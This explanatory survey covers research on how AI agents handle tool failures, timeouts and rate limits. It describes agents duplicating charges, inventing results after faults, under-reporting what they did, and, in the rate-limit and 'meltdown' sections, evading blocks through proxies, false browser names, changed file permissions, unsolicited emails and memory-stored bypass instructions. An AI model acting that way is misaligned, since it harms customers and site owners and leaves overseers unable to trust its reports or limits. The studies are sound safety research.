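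Li ran a much larger experiment, with nine models and 25,930 attempts at tasks such as billing customers and rolling out software. The test environment, Limbo, contains six simulated services and makes certain calls fail. It keeps a hidden record of every action that took effect and counts a double charge even if the agent refunds it later. When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked before acting and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the service had completed the action but returned a 500 error, the rates rose to 8% and 47%.

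Li also tried a version of the wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues had proposed. It hardly changed the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share was 77% with and without the wrapper, and for the weakest of the four models tested, it rose from 59% to 62%. The wrapper adds little for strong models because they already do the checking themselves.

How often models duplicate actions depends partly on the instructions. Every task in Limbo ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six models in cases where a check could have shown whether the action had already happened. Most of the increase came from the weaker models.

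### Requests that are still on their way

Checking is much less effective when the first request is still running. In another set of tests, the request timed out but took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. Typically, the agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these cases. The rate was 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models.

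All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lookups that lag behind events. Limbo's mail search, for example, shows a message only two minutes after the service has sent it. If the original email goes out 90 seconds after the request, it appears in the search at 210 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout after 30 seconds and then waits the documented two minutes will search at 150 seconds and find nothing.

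Li proved that checking can't fix this in general. Suppose the service accepts no keys and the request times out at time t₀. In one world, the request never runs. In another, it runs at t₀ + δ, where δ is longer than T + λ. Here λ is the delay before a finished action shows up in a lookup, and T is the time within which the agent always finishes the task in the first world. To finish in time, the agent has to resend the request by t₀ + T. Until then, it can observe only the same things in both worlds, so it resends the request in the second world too. The original request then also runs, and the action happens twice.

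The proof leaves two options. The agent can ask a person or report that it doesn't know the outcome, instead of finishing the task alone. Or the service can guarantee that no request will take effect more than a time Δ after the timeout. The agent then waits for Δ + λ, checks once, and can trust the result. Few services document such a limit, according to Li.

Waiting can also make tasks much slower. With the delay fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes, plus any documented lag, before checking reached exactly-once success in 99% of cases. Li then drew the delays at random from between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting five minutes gave 67%, and waiting an hour gave 84%, with an average of 50 simulated minutes per task. Having the harness attach an idempotency key to every action gave 94% in a minute and a half. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose to simulate, and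 the experiment can't show how often real services behave this way.

Surprisingly, the strongest models duplicated fewer actions when they had no lookup (13%) than when they had an up-to-date one (28%) or a delayed one (31%). They trusted what a lookup showed, but when they had none, they asked the simulated human operator in 87% of cases, and the operator knew the answer. A safety layer could also increase duplication. When GPT-6 Sol was told that Li's harness would verify an action before any repeat, it asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%. A real operator may be slower or less well informed than Li's, but the models' mistake was to treat an empty search result as proof that nothing would happen.

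### Whether models use the right key

In Limbo's normal setup, most actions didn't accept a key. Li then changed the services so that every action that wasn't already idempotent accepted one. The models attached keys in 98% of cases, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeats of late requests that reused the original key duplicated the action. Of another 56 repeats, where the first attempt had carried no key, 68% duplicated it. In two more, the model made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both duplicated the action.

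The service treats a key ending in "-retry1" as a different key, though a human reader would guess that it belongs with the original. Li suggests that the harness should fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a repeat. That seems sound, since ordinary software can do this bookkeeping without error.

The RetryBench experiments give another reason not to leave it to the model. Liu and colleagues used four synthetic tasks (starting an automated build, opening an issue, creating a release and posting a review comment) and collected 1,728 decisions, each a single choice after a timeout. In the first experiment, the prompt spelled out the contract, gave the original key and explained that a different key would offer no protection. Some versions of the prompt added one line with a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, two OpenAI models, reused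 the valid key in all 40 decisions under every version. Their sibling GPT-5.6 Luna did not:

| How the prompt described the invalid key | Luna reused the valid key | Luna used the invalid key | Luna left the task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

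With three further phrasings of each kind, Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the other key some kind of recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it used a neutral description. The word "recovery" carries a meaning, so the difference is more than sensitivity to formatting. Luna seems to have taken the label as a suggestion to use that key, although the contract in the same prompt ruled this out. The "unrelated" label caused no duplicates, but it made Luna give up on many tasks it could have completed safely.

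In the second experiment, there was no key and the lookup was weak, so the rule justified no retries. Terra, which had made no mistakes in the first experiment, retried in 358 of 384 decisions. Liu and colleagues don't score these as errors, because the prompts didn't explain that the lookup could be out of date. Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, also retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed, which is hard to explain if they were carefully judging the risk.

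These tests are narrow. The researchers chose the phrasings, switched off the models' reasoning and allowed one decision per task, with nothing to gain from waiting. They could not confirm that the model behind each name stayed the same, and they didn't test what happens when a key expires. A model that declines to retry at one step may also retry a few steps later in a longer task. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated 65% of late requests. The tasks and settings differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

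### Well-spaced retries that still do harm

Li also tested what happens when the harness retries by itself, as many client libraries do. The harness retried requests that ended in a timeout, server error or 429 response up to three times, with exponential backoff, before the model saw any error. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Every lost confirmation led to a duplicate action, because the harness had already retried by the time the model could have checked whether the first attempt had worked. These retries followed the norms for protecting a busy service, since they were few, well spaced and sent under the same identity.

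An action can be duplicated even if the agent never retries. In Limbo's redelivery tests, the network delivered a single request twice and the agent received an ordinary success message. The strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74% of these cases, and only an idempotency key sent with the first request could have prevented them.

The agents' own reports rarely help anyone find the duplicates, so a customer would probably notice the second $40 charge before the company did. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 attempts produced a duplicate. The agent reported 90% of them as completed, and for 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

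An agent makes an unsafe retry when it misjudges what repeating an action will do, and it can make that mistake without breaching anyone's limit. The agent that charges the customer again two minutes after a timeout uses the credential it was given, stays far below any rate limit and hides nothing from the payment service. Slowing it down further would not return the $40, and the service's rate limiter would count the two charges as ordinary requests.

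## How AI agents respond when a tool fails

A model has to judge from the text of an error message whether to retry, so researchers have to test whether it retries after temporary failures and stops after lasting ones. In a method called fault injection, they put software between the agent and its tools, make chosen calls fail, and record what the agent does next. In experiments from 2026, some small open models gave up after most errors of any kind, and one retried after almost every error. Larger models did better, but several still failed tasks they would probably have completed with one more call.

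### One habit for every error

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tests how models respond when a tool fails. It uses 60 short scenarios in which a model tries to look something up with a tool, such as a flight or a parcel, and runs each scenario with three kinds of error. The right response was to repeat the call after a transient error, to correct and resend it after a fixable error, whose message named a value to change, and to stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable error, such as a denial of permission. The tools only read data, so repeating a call couldn't duplicate an action.

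The table shows how often each model responded correctly when the error arrived in the usual way, as the result of the tool call. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Repeated the call after a transient error | Corrected the call after a fixable error | Stopped after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
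| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 23% | 100% |

In the main experiment, which covered the first six models, five repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases. The same five stopped after every unrecoverable error. However, Qwen3-8B stopped after nearly every error of any kind, so its 100% in the last column doesn't show that it could tell unrecoverable errors from others. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always called again, even when the error was unrecoverable. A test with only one kind of error would have rated each of these two models as either excellent or useless. The other models did respond differently to different kinds of error, to some extent. Gemma 4 12B, for example, corrected 80% of the fixable calls but repeated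 only 12% of the calls that just needed repeating.

### How the position of the error changes the next action

Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and its result from the conversation and instead described the failure in a note at the end of the user's message. All eight models then repeated the call after at least 92% of transient errors, and Qwen3-8B went from 0% to 100%. However, Qwen2.5-7B now stopped after only 30% of unrecoverable errors and Qwen3-8B after 60%, although both had always stopped before. The change made these two models more likely to repeat the call after either kind of error, but no better at telling the errors apart.

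The researchers also tried adding guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed" for a transient error. When the guidance was in the tool's result, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 33% to 100% on transient errors, but Qwen3-8B rose only from 0% to 8%. When the guidance was in the note, every model reached at least 98% on transient and fixable errors, and seven of the eight stopped after every unrecoverable error.

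The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which never stopped, even when the guidance included "Do not call any tool again." But it stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed call. In a second study, the larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the ordinary conversation. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and added the note to the user's request, but was 100% when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it. A harness that deletes failed calls from the conversation could therefore remove a model's ability to stop.

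Real conversations were harder than the short scenarios. The second study also took 30 points from recorded sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent, and injected the three kinds of error at each. Without help, the two Qwen models tested on them took the right next action in about 21% and 23% of cases. With the note in a new message, they did so in 56% and 58%. The points came from only six sessions, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but the gain was large for both models.

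### How often agents repeat failed calls

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied whole tasks instead of single decisions. Their software, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where it can return an error, corrupt or delay an answer, or never reply. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they had a language model classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public MCP projects. The mix was 91.3% permanent faults, 8.0% intermittent faults (which come and go) and 0.75% transient faults. The researchers call this mix a stress profile because people rarely report a fault that went away by itself, so the real share of transient faults is probably higher.

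A fault-injection study ran 25 tasks with two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each task was repeated three times under three conditions (no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with faults), for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger model kept no larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also completed 91.1% of the runs with faults, against 95.6% for the smaller model, though that difference could be chance. The results cover only one model family, and the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a modest benefit from size.

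The fall in scores is an imperfect measure of the agents' judgement. In most runs, a permanent fault affected every later call to any tool, so switching tools couldn't help. Some sensible behaviour also scored poorly. An agent that reported it couldn't query Google Maps and offered another approach scored zero, while one that converted units from memory without calling any tool scored 9.3.

The agents responded to 57% of 1,302 failed calls by calling a different tool next. After 22% they made no more calls and finished with a text answer, and after 21% they called the same tool again, possibly with different arguments. The framework made a large difference. The agent from the MCP-Bench benchmark, which writes a new plan every round, switched tools after 68% of failures and stopped calling after 11%. Under OpenAI's Agents SDK, the same two models switched after 33% and stopped calling after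 49%.

In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, or about 8%, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The longest chain was 12 retries, in a scientific computing task. In another run, the tools kept denying access, and the model wrote that this might be a permission issue and that it "could stop", but it continued until it ran out of turns.

Iannillo and colleagues examined the written reasoning of the larger model in the MCP-Bench agent and found that it did not precisely diagnose whether a fault was permanent or transient. They concluded that agents treat every failure as potentially transient. In the excerpts, however, the model often guessed that it had used the wrong parameters and tried to correct them, which seems closer to treating the failure as fixable. The experiment can't show whether these agents would respond differently to a temporary fault, because only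 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a higher rate of repeated calls, with agents calling the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. The experiment tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on 24 tasks, over 1,920 trials. Each trial with a fault had a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a plausible but wrong value. The 22.2% rate occurred in trials with a wrong value, where the agents received no error message. The rate was 21.4% after timeouts and 12.5% after a tool went missing.

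The count includes calls with changed arguments, so an agent that reads three different files in a row would count, although it may be working normally. Kraishan gives no comparison figure for trials without faults. A timeout added only about half a step to the average trial, which also suggests that most of these agents weren't stuck. Three or more identical calls in a row occurred in 0.8% to 1.8% of trials, depending on the fault.

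Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, counted retries of the same visibly failing call when the fault was permanent. The results look less contradictory once the definitions are side by side:

| Experiment | What counted as repetition | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | Three or more calls in a row to the same failing tool | 38 of 450 runs (8%) |
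| Kraishan | Three or more calls in a row to the same tool after a fault, with any arguments | 12.5% to 22.2% of trials |
| Kraishan | The same, with identical arguments | 0.8% to 1.8% of trials |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Three or more retries of the same visibly failing call | 129 of 1,535 runs (8%) |

### Failures that another call would have fixed

Giving up too early is harder to notice than a loop, because the agent simply stops. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark that can measure this. In its transient mode, a tool fails on the agent's first call and then works. In its permanent mode, the tool stays broken, and the agent has to find another route or, if there isn't one, stop. Faults can be explicit, with an error message, or implicit, with a plausible but wrong answer.

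Woo and colleagues ran ToolMaze's simplest level, where no alternative tools exist. To pass a task with a transient fault, a model had to call the failed tool again and then finish the task. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters passed 61% of tasks without a fault but only 2.7% with a transient one. Two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters fell from 83% to 45%. Nearly all the small models' failures here, and many of the larger models', happened because the model didn't call the tool one more time.

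The researchers then tested a recovery layer in the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The layer searches tool results for signs of failure, classifies each error by its wording, and adds the note and guidance in a new user message. It raised the small models' pass rate from 2.7% to 28.3% on transient faults and from 48.3% to 51.0% on permanent ones, an average gain of 14.2 points. The larger models gained 10.5 points on average. A pass on a permanent fault at this level means only that the model stopped, because the task could not be completed.

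The layer could have helped more if it had recognised more errors. Its rules gave the right guidance for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. Software that knew the exact kind of each fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. The layer had no measurable effect on the tasks from Kraishan's experiment, perhaps because correcting one step often doesn't change the final result of a long task.

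### Why one retry limit can't repair both errors

The same model can give up on a call that a retry would fix and still repeat calls that have no chance of succeeding. Woo and colleagues had Qwen Code fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. In one version, the service failed the first two requests with status 503 and then worked. In another, it always returned 403 with a message that access required a token. Without the recovery layer, Qwen3-32B passed half of the tasks in which the service recovered. When the service always refused, Qwen3-32B sent an average of 3.8 requests and Qwen3-8B sent 7.7. Qwen3-32B still wrote a result file in half of those runs, with data it must have invented, and Qwen3-8B did so in a third.

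Both models stopped after every unrecoverable error in the short scenarios, but they kept going in the coding agent, where they had a shell, files and a goal. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that stops in a simple test will also stop in real use.

In each of the 12 runs where the service refused access, the agent with the recovery layer sent one request, reported the problem and wrote no result file. On the tasks where the service recovered, Qwen3-32B now passed every time, but Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from a half to a third. There were only six tasks, so one task moves a model's pass rate by 17 percentage points.

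If a developer responded to these loops by allowing only one retry, the service that always refuses would no longer receive most of the useless requests. But the agent would fail every task that relies on the service that recovers, because that service only works on the third request. The limit also wouldn't make a model try again if it gives up after the first 503. A higher cap would allow the third request, but it would also allow more requests to the service that always refuses.

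A cap on identical calls would miss most of the repetition that Kraishan measured, because the agents usually changed the arguments. A cap on all calls to one tool would catch these repeats, but it would also stop an agent that has several files to read. A workable limit has to depend on the kind of failure. For example, it could allow a few attempts after a 503 and none after a 403 until somebody supplies a token. AWS's library already does something like this with error codes.

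### When an agent invents the result

Some agents give an answer without retrying or reporting the failure. Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files and permission settings, databases, a local web server, a shell and 30 tasks with known correct answers. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on these tasks with nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. Each retry had a 50% chance of success for the three transient types (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) and always failed for the other six.

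The share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Overall, 17% of runs ended in fabrication, which the researchers define as stating a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Fabricated answer | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Malformed output | 16% | 28% | 56% |
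| Permission denied | 15% | 78% | 7% |
| Timeout | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Network error | 14% | 28% | 58% |
| Login required | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| Command failed | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Not found | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Database locked | 6% | 39% | 55% |

Partial data produced the most fabrication. In one run, the tool returned only half of the rows in a file, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750. That answer would mislead a user, though "fabrication" may sound too harsh for a sum of real numbers. Similarly, Kraishan found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked.

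After being denied permission or asked to log in, 22% of agents retried the same call at least twice, although it could never succeed. The fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often agents retried, so retrying doesn't seem to lead them to invent things. Some agents also seemed to give up too early. When a database was locked, 39% of runs ended with the agent honestly reporting failure, although four retries would have worked about 94% of the time. Some of those agents may have been unlucky or failed for another reason.

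Telling the agents to report missing data and never invent a value cut fabrication after permission denials from 15% to 6%. With partial data, the same instruction made no real difference (38% before, 40% after) because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Combining a second, stronger model that watched for errors with automatic checks of the final answer reduced overall fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The second model's instructions were to retry a timeout once or twice but not to retry a denial.

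### How far the results reach stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or inexpensive models. The strongest models appear in Zhu and colleagues' own tests, which ran each model on all 400 ToolMaze tasks with a standard prompt and with a "failure-aware" one. The table shows task success when faults were explicit. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the standard prompt and the second for the failure-aware one.

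| Model | No fault, standard prompt | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% → 71.3% | 34.8% → 46.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost almost nothing to transient faults even without the special prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points without it but recovered nearly all of them with it, so the model could evidently handle these faults but often didn't. Permanent faults remained difficult for all three models. GPT-5.5 averaged 31% across the four fault types with the standard prompt and 44% with the special one, compared with 70% when there was no fault. Across models, success under faults improved with size 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task success did. This is compatible with the gpt-oss result, where a slow improvement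 would have been easy to miss.

None of these five experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent. Li's experiment on duplicate actions tested both models, which usually checked whether an action had gone through before repeating it. This suggests more care than the small models showed, but Li measured duplicate actions, not whether the models distinguished temporary failures from lasting ones.

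Stronger models are also better at getting around a refusal. In RetryRealistic, the agents normally couldn't change the permissions on a file. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that restriction on 24 tasks with permission denials, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2%. The researchers counted this as successful recovery, which is fair in a sandbox where the denial was an artificial fault, but on a company's server somebody may have set those permissions on purpose.

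## Rate limits and the difference between slowing down and getting around them

An agent that gets a 429 response has usually hit a limit that someone set deliberately. It can comply by waiting or sending fewer requests, or it can try to get around the limit. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how services count requests and why they limit them.

### How a service counts requests

A service has to decide which requests to count together, and may group them by key, account or network address. A customer with two keys gets two allowances if the service counts by key, but only one if it counts by account. Counting by address works without a login, but it treats everyone in an office that shares an address as a single client, and one client with ten addresses as ten.

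A common way to count is the token bucket, which AWS's libraries also use for their retry budget. To allow 60 requests a minute, a service might give each client a bucket that holds 60 tokens and add one token a second until the bucket is full. Each request takes a token, and the service returns a 429 when none is left. After Δ seconds without a request, the client has

tokens = min(60, previous tokens + Δ)

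A client can therefore make at most 60 + T requests in any period of T seconds. A client that starts with a full bucket can make 120 in the first minute, but only 60 in each minute after that.

A sliding window is stricter. The service records the time of each request and accepts a new one only if it has counted fewer than 60 in the past 60 seconds. The effect of continuing to retry depends on whether rejected requests count. Suppose a client ignores the 429s and keeps sending ten requests a second. If only accepted requests count, it gets 60 a minute through and wastes the other 540. If rejected requests count too, the window always contains about 600, and the service accepts nothing more until the client slows down. A 429 alone doesn't show which rule applies, so slowing down is the only safe choice.

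### What compliance costs

Suppose an agent needs 600 pages from a service that allows 60 requests a minute, with a token bucket that starts full. Ignoring download time, the first 60 pages arrive at once and the other 540 at one a second, so the agent waits nine minutes. It can often do better:

| What the agent does | Requests | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Empties the bucket, then sends one request a second | 600 | 9 min |
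| Gets a higher quota of 120 a minute | 600 | 4 min |
| Fetches only the 200 pages that have changed since its last visit | 200 | 2 min 20 s |
| Uses an official bulk download with 50 pages per request | 12 | none |
| Splits the work among ten accounts | 600 | none |

Using ten accounts saves nine minutes compared with waiting, and the bulk download saves as much without evading the limit. An unattended agent loses little by waiting nine minutes, provided its harness lets it wait that long. If the limit were 60 requests an hour, the same job would take nine hours, and at 60 a day it would take nine days. The task may be pointless by then, and the user should decide whether to narrow it, pay for more requests or drop it.

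### What a limit may be for

The simplest purpose of a rate limit is to keep demand within a service's capacity. Cloudflare's *봇과 인간의 비교를 넘어서기*, a post on telling wanted web traffic from unwanted, gives the example of a service that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200. It has to drop some of them, but dropping them at random may hit the clients it most wants to serve. Limiting each client is fairer, because one heavy user can't crowd out the rest. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, lists other reasons to tell clients apart, including attacks, bulk data extraction and fake account creation. Many services also use limits in their pricing and charge more for higher ones.

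The harm in evading a rate limit depends on what the limit is for. If it protects capacity, an agent that sends 600 requests at once from ten accounts may slow the service for others. If it separates free from paying customers, an agent using ten accounts takes something the provider sells, even if the servers are idle. If it is meant to slow the copying of a whole database, the harm is done once the agent has the data, even if its requests put little load on the servers. The agent usually sees only a 429 error and can't tell which purpose the limit serves.

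### A test for telling the two apart

An agent that receives a 429 can comply by waiting as long as the Retry-After header specifies, skipping requests the task doesn't need, batching requests where the service allows it, caching pages it has already fetched, using an official bulk source, or asking for a higher quota. It evades the limit if it continues with another account or key, from another address, under a false user agent, or through a mirror or proxy chosen to escape the block.

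One possible test is whether a change reduces demand on the service or only hides who is making the requests. This test sorts most of these changes correctly. Waiting leaves the total number of requests the same but lowers the number per minute, which is what the service limits. Batching and caching lower both numbers, while a new address or a false name hides the sender without reducing either.

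The test doesn't account for asking for a higher quota, which neither reduces demand nor hides it. This is acceptable because the service's operator knows about the extra demand and agrees to it. A better test is whether the operator would still accept the requests if it knew that they all came from one user and one task.

Suppose a user legitimately owns two keys. If the provider sells a separate allowance with each key, using both is within what the user paid for, though it may use up an allowance that another department needs. If the provider's terms set one limit per customer, and the provider counts by key only because that is easier, switching keys is evasion. An agent can't distinguish these cases by looking at the key or the request, so if it can't find out the terms, it should ask the user before switching.

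Using a public archive copy is mostly compliant. It puts no load on the original service and hides nothing, although the archive has to carry the load and may have a limit of its own. A proxy, by contrast, normally fetches the page from the original service at the time of the request, so the service does the same work for what appears to be a different visitor. Using the archive becomes doubtful when the limit exists to control copying, or when the owner has refused the agent outright. It would still pass the demand test in those cases, since the owner's servers do no work, but the owner was not trying to protect the servers.

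Parallel subagents can exceed a rate limit without anyone choosing to evade it. Suppose a service allows 60 requests a minute, and one task uses ten subagents that each send 60, for a total of 600. If the service counts requests by account, it will return 429s. But if it counts by address and each subagent runs on its own cloud machine, each one looks like a separate visitor within the limit. No subagent has lied, but the service's operator would have counted them together if it had known they were working on one task. To stay within the limit as a group, each subagent could send only six requests a minute. Ten people who each give their own agent a task are different, because each person has their own allowance.

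### What agents do after a 429

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when an ordinary error interrupts a harmless task, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address. They ran the agents in isolated software environments that could make a website return a 404 or a 429, or deny access to a local file. Nobody tried to trick the agents. They mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-5, in four harnesses (Claw Code, Codex, HAL Generalist Agent and Magentic-One), with fewer runs of seven other models.

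The researchers call an unsafe or harmful response to such an error an "accidental meltdown". They defined 13 kinds of behaviour, such as using administrator rights to read a protected file or emailing a stranger, and had a language model label each run. Of 2,000 runs with errors, 1,297 (64.85%) included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The labels seem fairly reliable. Human experts agreed with 96.5% of them in a sample of 260 behaviours. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same method found one medium-severity behaviour and none of high severity, so it wasn't simply flagging normal work. Agreement was lower with a second language model, which confirmed that a meltdown had occurred in 82% of 150 sampled cases.

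The rate limit produced the highest share of meltdowns:

| Error | Runs | Runs with a medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 429 rate limit | 180 | 91.7% |
| File that requires administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| Local file not found | 180 | 80.6% |
| Permission denied | 180 | 80.0% |
| 404 on a web page | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page only partly retrieved | 180 | 14.4% |
| Missing software package | 180 | 10.6% |

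The remaining 80 runs come from a pilot with Claude Opus 4.8. The 404 scenario makes up a large share of the total, so the overall figure depends partly on the mix of errors, but weighting the seven scenarios equally would change it only slightly, to about 62%.

Agents disclosed only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final answers. They left out 41% of the behaviours that succeeded, so failed attempts don't explain the omissions.

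With GPT-5, each harness had 18 runs in the 429 scenario. The table shows in how many of them the main behaviours occurred.

| Behaviour after a 429 | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access circumvention | 11 | 2 | 17 | 14 |
| Web reconnaissance (probing the site or searching widely for other copies) | 0 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakening the security of the connection | 13 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
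| Contacting third parties, or preparing to | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| False or unsupported claims | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

The same model circumvented the block in nearly every run in HAL and in very few in Codex, so the harness matters a lot. But Codex's low rate is only partly reassuring. Its runs with the block were about 60% shorter than those without an error, which suggests that it mostly gave up early. In 14 of the 18 blocked runs, it also made a false or unsupported claim, a category that includes saying without evidence that a file doesn't exist.

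### How much of this is evasion

"Remote access circumvention" occurred in 44 of the 72 GPT-5 runs with a 429 (61%). The category covers proxies, mirrors chosen to get past a block, false browser names and repeated retries of a rate-limited request. Jha and colleagues exclude only a single normal retry after a transient network error, so an agent that reloads the same page five times under its own identity can get the same label as one that uses a proxy. Reloading puts load on the service and breaks the norms of backoff, but it doesn't hide who the agent is or what it is doing. The labelling rules also do not allow a "low" rating for this category, so every case that gets the label counts towards the headline figure.

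The published counts don't separate the two kinds of behaviour, so at most 61% of these runs involved rate-limit evasion in the sense used here, if the labels are otherwise right. The true share could be much lower.

The objection barely changes the overall 64.85%. Across all seven scenarios, the label appears in 65 of 912 GPT-5 runs. Even if all of those cases were harmless and no other behaviour had occurred in the same runs, the share of GPT-5 runs with a meltdown would fall by about 7 percentage points. Most of the rest involves local files, invented findings and unsolicited emails, which have little to do with rate limits. Some other categories are also broad, however. For example, looking for an archived copy can count as web reconnaissance, even though it may be the most considerate option when a site is overloaded.

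In one published run, an agent mixed compliant and evasive steps. A user asked Magentic-One with GPT-5 to analyse a data file, but the site kept returning 429. The agent waited and reloaded, which was reasonable. It then changed the address to bypass cached copies and tried other parts of the site, which added to the site's load. It looked for an archived copy and found none, and a search engine blocked its queries as automated. It fetched pages through a third-party proxy, so its requests appeared to come from a different visitor, and found the owner's résumé. It took an email address from the résumé and wrote to the owner asking for the file, using an email tool that only simulated sending. It was still searching the owner's GitHub account when the run ended.

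Asking the owner for access is like asking for a higher quota, which is compliant. But the user hadn't authorised the agent to write to anyone, and the owner hadn't published their résumé so that software could send them requests.

Circumvention was more common in more capable models. Among OpenAI's models, it rose steadily from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest to the largest version of GPT-5.4. More reasoning effort generally increased it too. These comparisons rest on few runs per model, but they fit what Kaynar and colleagues found with file permissions.

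Runs with meltdowns were also longer than other runs with errors, so Jha and colleagues considered ending a run after a fixed number of steps. A cap of ten steps would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns but cut off 10.6% of the successful runs without errors. A cap of three would have prevented 70% but cut off 50%. Like a single limit on retries, a fixed cap prevents harm but also stops useful work.

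### Goal mode, and an episode of address guessing

The pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 covered four of the seven errors, including the 404 and the 429. Half of its 80 runs used the goal mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps the agent working until it meets a goal the user has set. Medium- or high-severity behaviours occurred in 53 runs (66%). There were 39 such behaviours in the normal runs, of which 26 succeeded, and 52 in goal mode, of which 35 succeeded. With only 40 runs in each mode, the size of the increase is uncertain. Opus 4.8 disclosed more of its behaviours than the other models did, leaving 32% out of its final answers.

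In one goal-mode run, the agent requested a file and got a 404. It worked out that something in its own environment (in fact, the researchers' test software) was blocking the site, recorded this in its notes and stopped, which was the right decision. The goal mode, which rewarded only a finished task, then prompted it to continue, and the agent wrote that it "should try harder to actually get the data". It found two ways around the block, saved working instructions for them in a memory file that later sessions can read, and kept looking for a file that had never existed. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the memory file.

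The episode with the most serious consequences happened while the researchers were still setting up. Magentic-One with GPT-5.2 got a 404 error for a text file on a researcher's website. It wrote a program to guess variants of the address and searched so intensively that search engines temporarily blocked it. It then found that researcher's GitHub account and collected and read every text file in it. One of the files was a well-known AI safety benchmark that contains requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

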